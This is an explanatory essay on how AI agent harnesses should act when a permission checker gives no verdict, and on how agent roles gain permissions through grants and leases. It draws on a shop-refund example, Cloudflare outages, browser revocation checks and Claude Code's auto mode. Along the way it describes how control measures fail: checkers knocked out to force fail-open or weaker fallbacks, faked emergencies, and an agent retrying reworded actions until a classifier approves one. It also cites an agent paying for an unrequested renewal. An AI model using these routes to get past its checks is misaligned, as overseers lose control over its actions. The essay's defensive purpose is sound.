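# Fail-closed and fail-up design for autonomous AI agents, and how agent roles gain permissions after launch

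## What fail-closed, fail-open and fail-up mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions that read a database, send an email, run a command or move money. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a structured request to run a tool with particular arguments, and ordinary software carries out the request. Before the software runs the tool, a component called the checker decides whether to allow the action. The checker can be a list of rules, a second model or a remote service. Designers must decide what should happen to an action when the checker gives no usable answer, and how an agent that starts with few permissions should gain more.

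For example, an online shop might launch a support agent that can read orders and draft refunds, while an employee reviews each draft and sends the money. Later, the shop might let the agent issue refunds itself.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model proposes a call to the order-lookup tool for that customer's order. The call goes to the harness, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes as the software layer connecting a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness passes the call to the checker, which returns a verdict of "allow", "deny" or "ask". If the verdict is "allow", the harness runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next call, such as a draft refund of $40. If the verdict is "deny", the call does not run. If it is "ask", the call waits for a reviewer, the person or stronger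 system that decides when the checker cannot.

A checker can also fail to reach any of the three verdicts. It may hang past its time limit, return something the harness cannot parse, or be unable to establish that a tool is the one somebody approved. The checker has then neither approved nor refused the action. *Security and Privacy Controls*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog usually cited as SP 800-53, makes the same distinction for filters that inspect files crossing between security domains. It separates a filter that stops unexpectedly from one that rejects a file for breaking policy.

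### The three defaults

A failure default is the rule that the harness follows when it has no valid verdict.

Under fail-closed, the action does not run. An electric lock that needs current to release its bolt works this way, so the door stays shut in a power cut, even for someone with a valid badge. Under fail-open, the action runs anyway. A fire door held shut by an electromagnet unlocks when the power fails, because its installer cared more about letting people out than keeping strangers out. Under fail-up, the action waits and a reviewer with more authority decides. For example, a shop clerk whose till has lost its connection calls the manager before paying a refund.

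A door can have different defaults for entering and leaving. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates a safe default with an emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use to leave only in an emergency. "Fail-safe" can mislead for the same reason. People who sell door hardware usually use it to mean that the door unlocks, while security engineers usually use it to mean that access stops. "Fail-closed" and "fail-open" are clearer because they describe the outcome.

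Fail-up overlaps with the other two outcomes. The clerk pays nothing while waiting for the manager, so during that time fail-up has the same effect as fail-closed. The difference is that the decision passes to someone else, who may not respond. *The Escalation Path for High-Impact Agent Actions* (2026), a short blog post, lists the case where no response arrives among the things an escalation path has to define, and this seems to determine whether a design is really fail-closed or fail-open. The shop's system is fail-closed if an unanswered refund request stays unpaid, but fail-open if a timer approves it after an hour.

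OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same problem, and their responses roughly match the three defaults. An invoice workflow encounters a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee recognizes that renewing it would be a new commitment and escalates. The software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help get the invoices processed, and attempt the payment. The match is imperfect because no checker has failed. The vendor and the amount may both be within limits, but nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts. The example still suggests why the default needs to be set explicitly. Older software often stopped at the edge of its rules because it had no further instructions, whereas a model can nearly always generate another action to try.

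### Where the older ideas come from

The security case for refusing by default is about sixty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored data. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless stated conditions permit it, instead of allowing access unless a listed exception forbids it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

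They give two reasons for this. First, any large system contains objects that nobody thought about properly, and it is safer if those are inaccessible. Second, a bug in a mechanism that gives permission tends to shut out a legitimate user, which staff notice quickly, while a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may never be noticed in normal use.

Strictly, this argument is about design mistakes and forgotten objects, and it does not mention a checker that times out. The shop's checker could deny every call missing from its list, as the principle requires, and the harness around it could still run every call that got no reply. Still, the step from "no rule permits this" to "nothing answered" is natural, and the point about noticing failures also applies. People complain within minutes when an agent stops working during an outage, but an agent that carries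 on unchecked looks healthy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) takes this step explicitly. Its proposed architecture implements fail-safe defaults as fail-closed behavior, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every enforcement layer it touches positively carries out its part of the decision.

Refusing access could also do harm in the 1975 scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use, where an intruder stops an authorized user from working, as one of three kinds of security violation. An intruder can cause it by crashing a fail-closed checker.

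Another of the eight principles is least privilege, which means a program or person should hold only the permissions the task needs. The stated reasons are that narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error, and reduce the number of programs an auditor must examine when someone suspects misuse. Neither reason depends on the program being hostile. A support agent could cause damage by misreading an order number.

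Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind that result may have changed. The allow rule in agent software, a stored setting that lets a class of actions run without asking, is a modern version of this shortcut.

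NIST's wording is less specific about the direction of failure than the 1975 paper. Control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", has the organization specify the state to fail to, the failures and components covered, and the information that must survive the failure. It doesn't require that state to be closed. The accompanying discussion mentions preventing injury to people and destruction of property, which for a fire door means failing open. An organization could therefore meet SC-24 with any of the three defaults, as long as it chose one and wrote it down. The catalog also has a boundary-protection item titled "Fail Secure".

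The least privilege control, AC-6, is firmer. It requires organizations to allow only the access that users, or processes acting on their behalf, need for their assigned tasks. An enhancement to AC-6 requires organizations to review privileges periodically and remove any that can no longer be justified. This wording comes from release 5.1 of the catalog. The *Access Control* page of FedRAMP, the US program that vets cloud services for federal agencies, cites release 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026.

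### Fail-up and escalation

The idea behind fail-up also appears in the 1975 paper, under other names. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An early example in the paper is an airline that withholds its passenger list from reservation clerks, so that a request from a law enforcement agency reaches the right level of management. In both cases the system is working and leaves a decision to a person. Fail-up is a small extension of this, in which a decision passes upward because the checker has failed.

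"Fail-closed" is an established term. Tallam uses it, and so does *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report on evaluating company agents. *CAGE-1* treats failing closed as one acceptable response when authority is absent or evidence is incomplete, alongside escalating, quarantining or narrowing the action. "Fail-up" is less established. The closest phrase seems to be "fail upward instead of failing forward", in the March 2026 blog post on escalation paths, which is a weak source. The term is useful mostly because it parallels "fail-closed" and "fail-open".

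Most texts say "escalation" rather than "fail-up", and they mean something broader by it. UiPath's *Escalations*, documentation from a maker of business automation software, uses the word for sending a decision to a human for validation, approval or manual help when a business exception occurs, which can happen while every component is working. UiPath also lets users store the resolution of an escalation and apply it automatically to similar cases later, so one manager's answer can become something like an allow rule. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists "manual process escalation" as a fallback when a tool breaks. A broken tool differs from a broken checker because if the refund tool is down, no refund goes out whatever the default is.

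*CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for combining several security controls around one agent, comes closest to fail-up in substance. It separates "escalate" from "deny" because missing proof does not show that the user asked for anything forbidden. For example, an invoice amount can be legitimate but insufficiently validated. Escalation can then require a signed confirmation of the source, a narrower confirmation from the user, a fresh login, or human approval tied to a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of the exact action, so that approval of a $40 refund cannot be used for a $400 one. Invalid signatures, role violations and out-of-date state remain hard failures under the proposal. This split seems right because a reviewer can supply missing proof, whereas a forged signature is evidence against the request, and escalating it mostly gives the forger another chance to get it approved.

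*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that if nobody can name the owner of a decision, escalating it cannot produce a verdict that anyone answers for. It recommends that each flag identify the owner, what is at stake, the evidence, the available options with a recommendation, why automation could not decide, what is paused and what will restart it. For the shop, a message reading "checker timeout" would not be enough. The manager needs to see the order, the amount and the photo of the lamp, and to know that a $40 refund is on hold until she answers.

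### Role, grant and possible damage

A role is a named job for an agent, with permissions attached. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read something differs from permission to write it. The shop's role is "support agent", and at launch it has permission to read orders and draft refunds.

A grant is one act of giving permissions, with a scope and a duration. Suppose that after three months the shop's head of support allows the agent to issue refunds of up to $50 each for the next thirty days. The role keeps its name, but the agent can now do more. When the thirty days run out, its active authority (the permissions it can use at that moment) shrinks back to reading and drafting unless somebody renews the grant. OpenAI recommends time-limited grants like this one over standing expansions of authority. Such a grant also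 needs a ceiling, a limit that nothing the agent does can raise.

A useful measure of how much a role can do is what OpenAI's guide calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the launch role, that is a bad draft plus whatever follows from reading customer records. OpenAI discusses an almost identical agent, which summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, and points out that approval before sending doesn't undo the reading or stop the data from leaving by another permitted path. After the head of support's grant, the maximum completed effect includes money that has left the shop. Sure draws the same line for a finance agent, which may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the approval requirement is met.

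The possible damage depends on both the failure default and how much the agent's role permits. Suppose the checker stops responding for an hour, and in that hour a confused or manipulated agent proposes 200 refunds.

| Default | Launch role: reads orders, drafts refunds | Wider role: also issues refunds up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 200 unchecked drafts, which an employee can still discard | Up to 200 × $50 = $10,000 leaves the shop unchecked |
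| Fail-closed | No drafts; employees write refunds by hand | No refunds; customers wait |
| Fail-up | 200 drafts wait for a reviewer | 200 refunds wait; any loss depends on what the reviewer approves |

With the narrow role, failing open takes up some staff time and exposes some order records, which a shop might reasonably accept to keep its help desk running. The same default puts $10,000 at risk once someone widens the role, so a default chosen at launch is worth reviewing each time the role gains a permission. None of the three defaults helps when the checker responds on time but gives the wrong answer.

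The $10,000 figure assumes that the payment system enforces the $50 limit. If only the checker enforces it, failing open removes the limit too, and the largest possible loss is whatever the agent's payment credential allows. For example, if a shop gives its launch agent a full-access payment key and relies on the checker to block its use, the agent can issue refunds of any size whenever the checker fails open. OpenAI advises companies to enforce authorization separately at the affected resource and to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

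## Reasoning about failure: timeouts, unreachable checks and unverified tools

### What a timeout leaves unknown

A harness usually detects a failed checker by waiting. It sends the proposed refund to the checker and gives up if no reply arrives within, say, five seconds. The checker may have crashed, it may be working through a backlog, or the network may have lost its reply. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, the harness can't tell a crashed checker from a slow one however long it waits, so every time limit is partly a guess. With a longer limit, the harness mistakes fewer slow checks for failed ones, but customers may wait longer.

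Late verdicts cause trouble too. Suppose the harness stops waiting for the checker and passes the refund to the manager, who refuses it because the photo shows a different lamp. If the checker's "allow" arrives ten minutes later and the harness acts on it, the refund goes out despite her refusal. The harness should therefore discard any verdict that arrives after its deadline, and it must label each request so that it can tell which verdict belongs to which request.

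A timeout in the tool is worse. Say the checker allows a $40 refund, the harness sends it to the payment system, and no reply comes back. Either the request never arrived, or the payment went through and the confirmation was lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may get $80, and if it assumes success, the customer may get nothing. The failure default doesn't help here, because the checker didn't fail.

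The usual remedy is to give the refund an identifier before the first attempt and have the payment system remember which identifiers it has paid. A second request with the same identifier then pays only if the first one never arrived. The harness has to create the identifier, because if the model writes a new one on each attempt, the payment system will treat the retry as a separate refund. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose something similar for robots that take plans from a language model. Their checker keeps a permanent registry of one-time steps and refuses any step already listed as used. They point out that this protection fails if a crash restores the registry to an earlier snapshot, because a used authorization then looks unused. A shop that restores its refund records from last night's backup could repeat a refund for the same reason.

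### When to retry

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) presents a design for organizing groups of agents, backed by a prototype and small tests. The design sorts faults into transient, deterministic and systemic. A transient fault, such as a brief tool timeout, may clear by itself, so the agent can retry. A deterministic fault, such as a malformed request or a missing permission, will recur on every retry, so the task should stop and escalate. A systemic fault affects several groups of agents or the control system itself, and it trips a breaker for the whole organization.

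A lost packet, a photo so large that the checker always times out on it, and a dead checker can look identical on the first timeout, because each produces five seconds of silence. The harness can only tell them apart by counting failures. Zhu's design caps the number of restarts within a time window and escalates repeated failures. The prototype's cap is three, though Zhu doesn't claim that three is right in general.

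AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests keeping the failure count where every agent can read it. Its example thresholds are five consecutive timeouts, or errors on half of all calls in a 60-second window. Agents then stop calling the service, except to test it every 30 seconds. Sharing the count matters because forty agents that each make four attempts send 160 requests to a service that was already degraded.

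Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other websites. During an outage in 2025, its engineers had already fixed the original fault when a backlog of logins, together with retries, overloaded the customer dashboard and reduced its availability for another 50 minutes (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

After a cutoff, agents stop asking the checker, so their later actions have no verdict and the default applies. AWS suggests routing to an alternative model when the main one is unavailable, and a shop could do the same for a model-based checker. If the backup checker is weaker, the system partly fails open, and anyone who can knock out the main checker can force the switch to the weaker one.

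### Comparing the defaults by expected cost

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue large refunds, and 0.1% of the refunds the agent proposes are bad, at a cost of $500 each. If the checker fails and the refunds run anyway (failing open), the average cost is 0.001 × $500 = $0.50 per refund. If the refunds wait (failing closed), nearly all of the delayed customers are honest. If each delay costs the shop $2 in staff time and goodwill, failing closed costs about $2 per refund, four times as much as failing open.

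More generally, let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are bad, *L* the loss from a bad one, and *D* the loss from delaying a good one.

- Failing open costs *pL* per action.
- Failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*D* per action.
- The two are equal when *p* = *D* / (*L* + *D*).

For this shop the break-even point is 2/502, or about 0.4%. If more than roughly one refund in 250 is bad, failing closed is cheaper.

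The 0.1% comes from ordinary days, but someone who can cause the outage will do it when they have bad refunds ready to submit. If half the refunds during the outage are bad, failing open costs 0.5 × $500 = $250 per action, while failing closed costs $1, because only delays to legitimate refunds cost the shop money.

The shop may not know whether a given outage is an attack, but it can calculate how common attacks must be before failing closed is the better default. On these figures, the threshold is about 0.6% of outages, or one in 170, assuming each outage affects the same number of refunds. This is so low that a shop with no history of attacks could easily have the wrong default without any sign of it in its records.

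For fail-up, suppose a reviewer spends four minutes on each refund, which costs $2, and misses one bad refund in ten. This miss rate is invented; experiments on reviewers give better figures. Fail-up then costs about $2.05 per refund on an ordinary day and $27 under attack, not counting the customer's wait. During an attack, asking a person therefore costs much less than failing open but much more than failing closed for a while. A reviewer is worth the cost when waiting is expensive, for example if the checker might be down for days.

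The agent's actions differ in ways the discussion so far has ignored. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the strength of controls to an action's stakes, whether it can be reversed, and how much the agent's design lets the agent do. It counts financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. This seems like a good reason to set the default separately for each kind of action, so that the shop could fail open on drafts and closed on refunds.

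A lot then depends on whether an outsider can make the checker fail. This may be fairly easy with agents, because the checker often reads text from customers, who can write a message so long that the checker times out or so strange that it returns an answer the harness can't parse. Chepuri and Srivastava also assume an attacker who can flood the checker with invalid actions.

### Soft-fail certificate checks in browsers

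Browser makers faced the same choice years earlier. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. If the site loses control of its private key, the authority revokes the certificate, and a browser can check with the authority whether a certificate has been revoked before trusting the site. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* uses "hard fail" (fail-closed) for assuming that a certificate is invalid when the browser can't determine its status, and "soft fail" (fail-open) for assuming that it is valid.

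ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a blog post by a Chrome developer, describes a test of how browsers handled failed revocation checks. The developer put a proxy between the browser and the internet that passed ordinary secure connections through but answered every revocation check with a server error. Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 dropped the extra badge it shows for higher-security certificates, which the developer didn't notice until a reader pointed it out. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a small warning that it also used for a much more common fault. Chrome refused to connect only for sites that had opted into a stricter mode, and the developer later changed that behavior.

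Browser makers had practical reasons for soft-fail. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi often makes people sign in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the authority's servers, so a strict browser could never load the sign-in page. Strict checking would also have made each authority a single point of failure. The 2011 post describes a hypothetical six-hour outage at a large authority that makes a large part of the secure web unreachable.

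But an attacker on the same Wi-Fi as the victim can impersonate a site and block the revocation check at the same time. An attacker close to the website's servers usually can't block the check, so it still works. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which may work 99% of the time and still be worthless. Like the shop's 0.1%, the 99% is misleading because it describes days when nobody is attacking.

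Chrome's developers planned to avoid this dilemma by replacing live revocation checks with a list of revoked certificates, sent to browsers through the existing update system. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, rather than only during the attack, as with a live check.

Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed list of all revocations in public certificate logs, which Firefox stores locally and updates every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla planned to drop live revocation checks for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142.

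The equivalent for an agent is a signed copy of the rules stored beside the harness, so that ordinary verdicts need no network call. But the copy can be out of date, so with a 12-hour update cycle, a permission withdrawn at noon could stay in effect until midnight. The copy also can't show current facts, such as whether another employee has already refunded this order.

### The costs of failing closed

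The more checks a fail-closed system requires, the more often an outage will block its actions. AuthGuard-R allows an action only if every check passes, including the signature, the expiry time, the registry, the robot's identity, the scope of the mission and any required approval. Suppose a system has five required checks, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently. All five are available 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%, so the system blocks 0.5% of actions just because a check is unavailable. If each step of a 20-step task independently had a 0.5% chance of being blocked this way, nearly 10% of tasks would stall. In practice outages cluster, so fewer tasks would stall, but many of them would stall at the same time.

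Stopping halfway can also do harm. If the checker fails after an agent cancels a customer's order but before it places the replacement, the customer is left with no order. Designers can prepare a step that undoes the earlier one, which AWS calls a compensating transaction. But a strict fail-closed rule would block the undo step too, because it needs approval from the same failed checker.

Chepuri and Srivastava handle the physical version of this problem with a short list of emergency actions. Their checker fails closed for ordinary work, refusing requests when there is a registry error, out-of-date state or a crash in the rule engine. A separate policy authorizes the emergency actions in advance under narrow conditions, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. They also warn against letting a controller run the model's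 raw output when the checker crashes.

Their experiments don't test any of this. Across 240 attack trials with two models, the models proposed 109 unauthorized actions and AuthGuard-R refused all 109, but it was running normally each time. Emergency actions are an obvious target for attackers, who can fake an emergency, so the conditions on them matter a lot. In an early test scenario about returning to base, the mission's rules omitted the condition that the battery had to be low, and the checker accepted the action until the researchers added that condition. A shop's list of emergency actions might contain "put this order on hold" and "tell the customer a person will reply", and it should probably contain nothing that moves money.

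#### Cloudflare's outages

After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare decided that it had failed closed in the wrong places. In November, a database change doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection module loads. The file exceeded a fixed limit and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, so visitors to customers' sites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Prince explains that customers with rules to block bots then turned away large numbers of real people.

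The older software's failure was in some ways more worrying, because a missing score looked like a real one. An agent's checker could fail the same way if it recorded a missing risk score as zero, which would presumably mean "safe" and let every action run. "No verdict" should have its own value that no rule can process as a score.

Cloudflare (2025) also describes the December outage, in which engineers turned off an internal testing tool and exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected customers accounting for roughly 28% of the company's web traffic. Neither outage involved an attack. Cloudflare calls the existing behavior "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and promises that software encountering a corrupt configuration file will fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open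 or closed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff between security and reliability, and puts rushed security patches in the same category. Cloudflare was rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability when the December outage began.

According to a later Cloudflare report, from 2026, the company's software first falls back on the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, engineers have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. They chose to fail open for bot detection.

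This is a weak argument for letting unchecked refunds through. An unscored web request is usually harmless, while a website outage is expensive, so *pL* is small and *D* is large. Even at Cloudflare, the service that controls logins to companies' private applications failed closed in November. New logins produced an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. Trying the last good configuration first seems to carry over to agents better than failing open does.

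### Reviewer capacity and unanswered escalations

Fail-up depends on somebody having time to decide. If 20 escalations arrive each hour and each takes four minutes to review, they create 80 minutes of work. One reviewer can clear only 15 of them in an hour, so the queue grows by five an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 cases are waiting, and the newest will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes for a decision.

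Staying just under the limit isn't enough either, because escalations arrive in bursts. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and variable handling times, cases wait an average of 8 minutes when one reviewer gets 10 an hour, and 56 minutes when the reviewer gets 14.

When a checker fails, every action loses its verdict at once, which creates the worst kind of burst for the reviewer. If the agent proposes 200 refunds during a one-hour outage, the reviewer gets more than 13 hours of work. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive its alerts, and Chepuri and Srivastava expect that waiting for supervisors may take longer than all the computation in their system. So a shop probably wants to fail up only when a delay would do real harm, and to fail closed in all other cases until the checker returns. It can also cap the review queue.

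The reviewer must also be reachable during the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both incidents, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization routes for 18 key services and tested its emergency procedures in a drill with more than 200 people. If the shop's manager logs into the approval page through the same service that the checker depends on, a failure of that service disables the checker and locks out the manager.

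Some escalations will get no answer, so they need their own default. When no human is online, Zhu's rule lets reversible work go ahead if somebody approved it in advance, while riskier decisions wait in a queue or stop. Queued requests also need a time limit. If a refund request waits from Friday to Monday, a colleague may already have paid it by hand. It would be safer for the request to expire unpaid after a set time, with a message to a named person, and for the agent to make a new proposal if the customer still needs the money.

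Approvals go out of date in the same way. AuthGuard-R's design ties each approval of a high-risk action to that exact action, a summary of the current state, an expiry time and a counter, so that nobody can reuse an old approval in a new situation.

### Verifying a tool

Many agents use tools that outside companies publish and update, so a checker can work correctly and still approve a call to a tool that has changed since the shop approved it. Before a call, the harness needs to establish who published the tool and whether its description or code differs from the approved version.

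The model reads a tool's description to decide when and how to call the tool. Someone who adds "always include the customer's home address" to the description of a parcel-tracking tool can change what the agent sends out without touching any code.

When the shop approves a tool, it can store the publisher's public key and a hash of the tool's description, input format and code. Before the tool runs, the harness computes the hash again, and a different result means something has changed. The harness also checks the publisher's digital signature. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the content and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is safe or well written. They are writing about robot missions, but the same is true of tools, since a publisher can sign a harmful update.

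| What the harness finds | What it means | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, same hash | Same publisher, same content | Send the call to the checker as usual |
| Valid signature, different hash | Someone with the publisher's key released a new version | Keep using the approved version; have a reviewer examine the new one |
| Invalid signature | Forgery or corruption | Refuse the call and alert someone |
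| No way to check | Nothing, either way | Use a stored approved copy if it is recent enough; otherwise hold the call and escalate |

The last row resembles a checker timeout, and Cloudflare's "fail stale" is a sensible first response to it. But the old version may contain the flaw that the update fixes. An attacker who knows about the flaw might block verification to keep the old version in use, so that version needs an age limit. Once it reaches the limit, the choice again depends on what the tool does. An unverified tool that looks up public holidays might be worth running with no access to customer data, but one that issues refunds is not worth running.

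Tools that run on the publisher's own servers are harder to verify. The harness can hash the description it receives but can't inspect the code behind it, so the shop can only take the publisher's word on whether that code has changed. The shop can still confirm which server is answering and give the tool a credential so narrow that a bad version can do little with it.

### Leases

Time-limited grants, such as the head of support's thirty-day one, are also called leases. They help when messages get lost, because a lease expires on its own, while taking a permission away normally requires a message.

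Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the mechanism for computers that keep local copies of shared files. They claim that when a component stops or loses messages, but sends no false ones, only performance suffers and the data stays correct, and that short leases keep the slowdown small. The 2011 ImperialViolet post recommends the same approach for certificates. If each certificate lasted only a few days, an authority could revoke one by declining to renew it, and a six-hour outage at the authority would inconvenience nobody.

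The length of a lease limits both how long an agent can keep working when renewal fails and how long it can keep a permission that someone has tried to withdraw. Suppose the shop's agent holds a one-hour lease on issuing refunds and renews it every 30 minutes. If the renewal service fails, the agent can keep working for at least 30 minutes. If the manager tries to withdraw the permission and her message never arrives, the agent keeps it for at most an hour. That could cost the shop up to $10,000, the same as an hour of failing open. A 15-minute lease cuts that to $2,500, but if the agent renews it at the halfway point, an eight-minute outage can stop its work.

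Zhu builds the whole system on leases. An agent with no task has no permissions beyond a private workspace and some harmless basic functions. Each task comes with a lease that names the agent, the task, the permissions, a budget and an expiry time. The lease closes when the task finishes, the time or budget runs out, somebody orders a halt, or the agent misses a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. Because a tool call may be in progress when the lease closes, each call has a preset rule to finish or cancel. For a refund, finishing and recording the result is probably safer, because canceling after the request has gone out would again leave it unclear whether the money has left.

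Zhu argues that an operator can stop all further changes by agents by issuing no new leases and revoking the active ones. This requires every action to pass through the system that checks leases. A shared password or a tool that bypasses the harness violates this condition, as Zhu acknowledges. The component that enforces lease expiry also needs a reliable clock, since a slow clock lengthens every lease.

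Renewal also has to involve some judgment. A script could renew the agent's lease every half hour regardless of what the agent has been doing. The lease would still expire if the script or its server died, which protects the shop. But as long as the script runs, the agent's permission is in effect permanent.

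## Documentation and code audits: what agent software does when a check gives no verdict

A company that buys an agent also gets the vendor's choices about timeouts, retries and escalation. These choices are easiest to see in coding agents, because their makers publish detailed manuals and some also publish the code. Suppose the shop's programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the web page where customers request returns. The Claude model proposes edits and commands, and the Claude Code program carries them out on her computer.

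### The order of decisions in Claude Code's auto mode

According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

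The classifier sees only some of the actions. For each one, Claude Code takes the first step that applies:

1. If a stored allow, ask or deny rule matches the action, that rule decides.
2. If the action only reads, or edits a file in the project folder, it runs.
3. Any other action goes to the classifier.

Some exceptions make this order stricter. Writes to protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches. No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognizes as deleting the user's home folder or another critical location.

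In the programmer's session, Claude edits the returns page without review. It runs the test suite because she has stored an allow rule for that command. It then proposes a change to the live order database, and the classifier reviews the proposal. The classifier blocks production migrations by default, and Claude usually receives the name of the rule the action broke.

The order also determines what an outage affects. If the classifier goes down, Claude can still read files, edit the project and run any command that has an allow rule, but everything in step 3 stops. This is close to setting a separate default for each kind of action, since easily reversed work continues while riskier work stops. But that depends on the stored rules being sensible, because allow rules apply even when the classifier is down.

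### What happens when the classifier gives no verdict

For step 3, Claude Code can either have the server review actions as part of its ordinary requests to the model or send separate requests to a classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

If the server doesn't review a session, for example because a company's proxy removes the request for review, Claude Code falls back to its own classifier. If the server is reviewing the session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action. This can happen because the response ends early, the results are unreadable or, on a direct connection to Anthropic, the check times out.

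The action does not run unreviewed in either case. But the fallback, like any backup checker, could weaken the system if Claude Code's own classifier is more lenient than the server's review.

Claude Code's classifier can also fail. Anthropic's error reference lists rate limits, overload, server errors, timeouts, lost connections and replies that Claude Code can't parse. In each case, the action doesn't run. Claude receives an error message and usually tries again.

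A separate safety filter sometimes refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying doesn't help, because the filter would refuse the same text again. Claude Code denies the action, but tells Claude that the denial isn't a judgment about the action's safety and to continue with other tasks. In Zhu's terms, the refusal is a deterministic fault, although here the task continues without the action instead of stopping.

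Claude Code fails up in one case. If a conversation is too long for Claude Code's classifier and the software can't shorten it automatically, an interactive session shows the user an ordinary permission prompt.

Auto mode stops Claude's turn after the server returns ten responses in a row without a verdict. Claude Code also waits before some of the resulting denials to delay the next attempt. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so during an outage an agent could keep proposing actions that would all be denied.

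Claude Code also discards some verdicts that no longer fit the situation. If the user switches permission modes while a check is pending, Claude Code ignores the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have required that check. If a hook (a small program the user has attached) changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the review covered different text.

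Users may not notice when a check fails to give a verdict. Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode describes a list where users can see recent denials and mark one for retry. If the classifier's reply doesn't parse, or the safety filter refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action without adding it to the list. This keeps failed checks separate from the classifier's decisions, but anyone who audits only that list will miss the failed checks.

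A failure can also look like a normal verdict. If the programmer writes "don't push until I've looked at it", the classifier treats her message as a reason to block pushes. But it rereads the conversation for each check, and Claude Code may compress a long conversation and lose that message. The classifier can then return a valid "allow" for the push she had forbidden. No failure default would catch this, because the classifier returned a verdict. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

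### Repeated blocks and runs with nobody present

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total during a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either threshold.

This is an escalation for persistent disagreement between the agent and its checker. It isn't quite fail-up, since the classifier has given a verdict each time. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. They could also mean the agent keeps looking for a way around a refusal, and a person is probably better placed to tell which.

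A scheduled job that runs at night has nobody to ask. Anthropic documents different behavior for these non-interactive runs, unless the operator has supplied a tool that answers permission prompts:

| What happens | With a user present | With nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| The server gives no verdict | Action denied; the turn stops after ten such responses in a row | Action denied; the run ends with an error after ten such responses in a row |
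| Claude Code's own classifier is down or its reply doesn't parse | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier | The user decides | Action doesn't run; the run continues |
| The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total | The user decides on further actions | Action doesn't run; the run continues |

An unattended run can end because the server gives no verdicts, but repeated refusals by the classifier don't end it. This makes some sense because an agent that can't change the database may still have useful work to do elsewhere. The drawback is that the agent can keep trying to change the database.

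Suppose a classifier wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one bad proposal gets through is 14% after three attempts, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts aren't independent: a classifier often classifies a reworded command the same way. Still, a limit on attempts reduces the chance that a bad proposal gets through, and the unattended run has no limit.

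Operators have to choose this arrangement. Since version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs start in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode. Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval, unless a stored rule or a program answering for the operator approves it.

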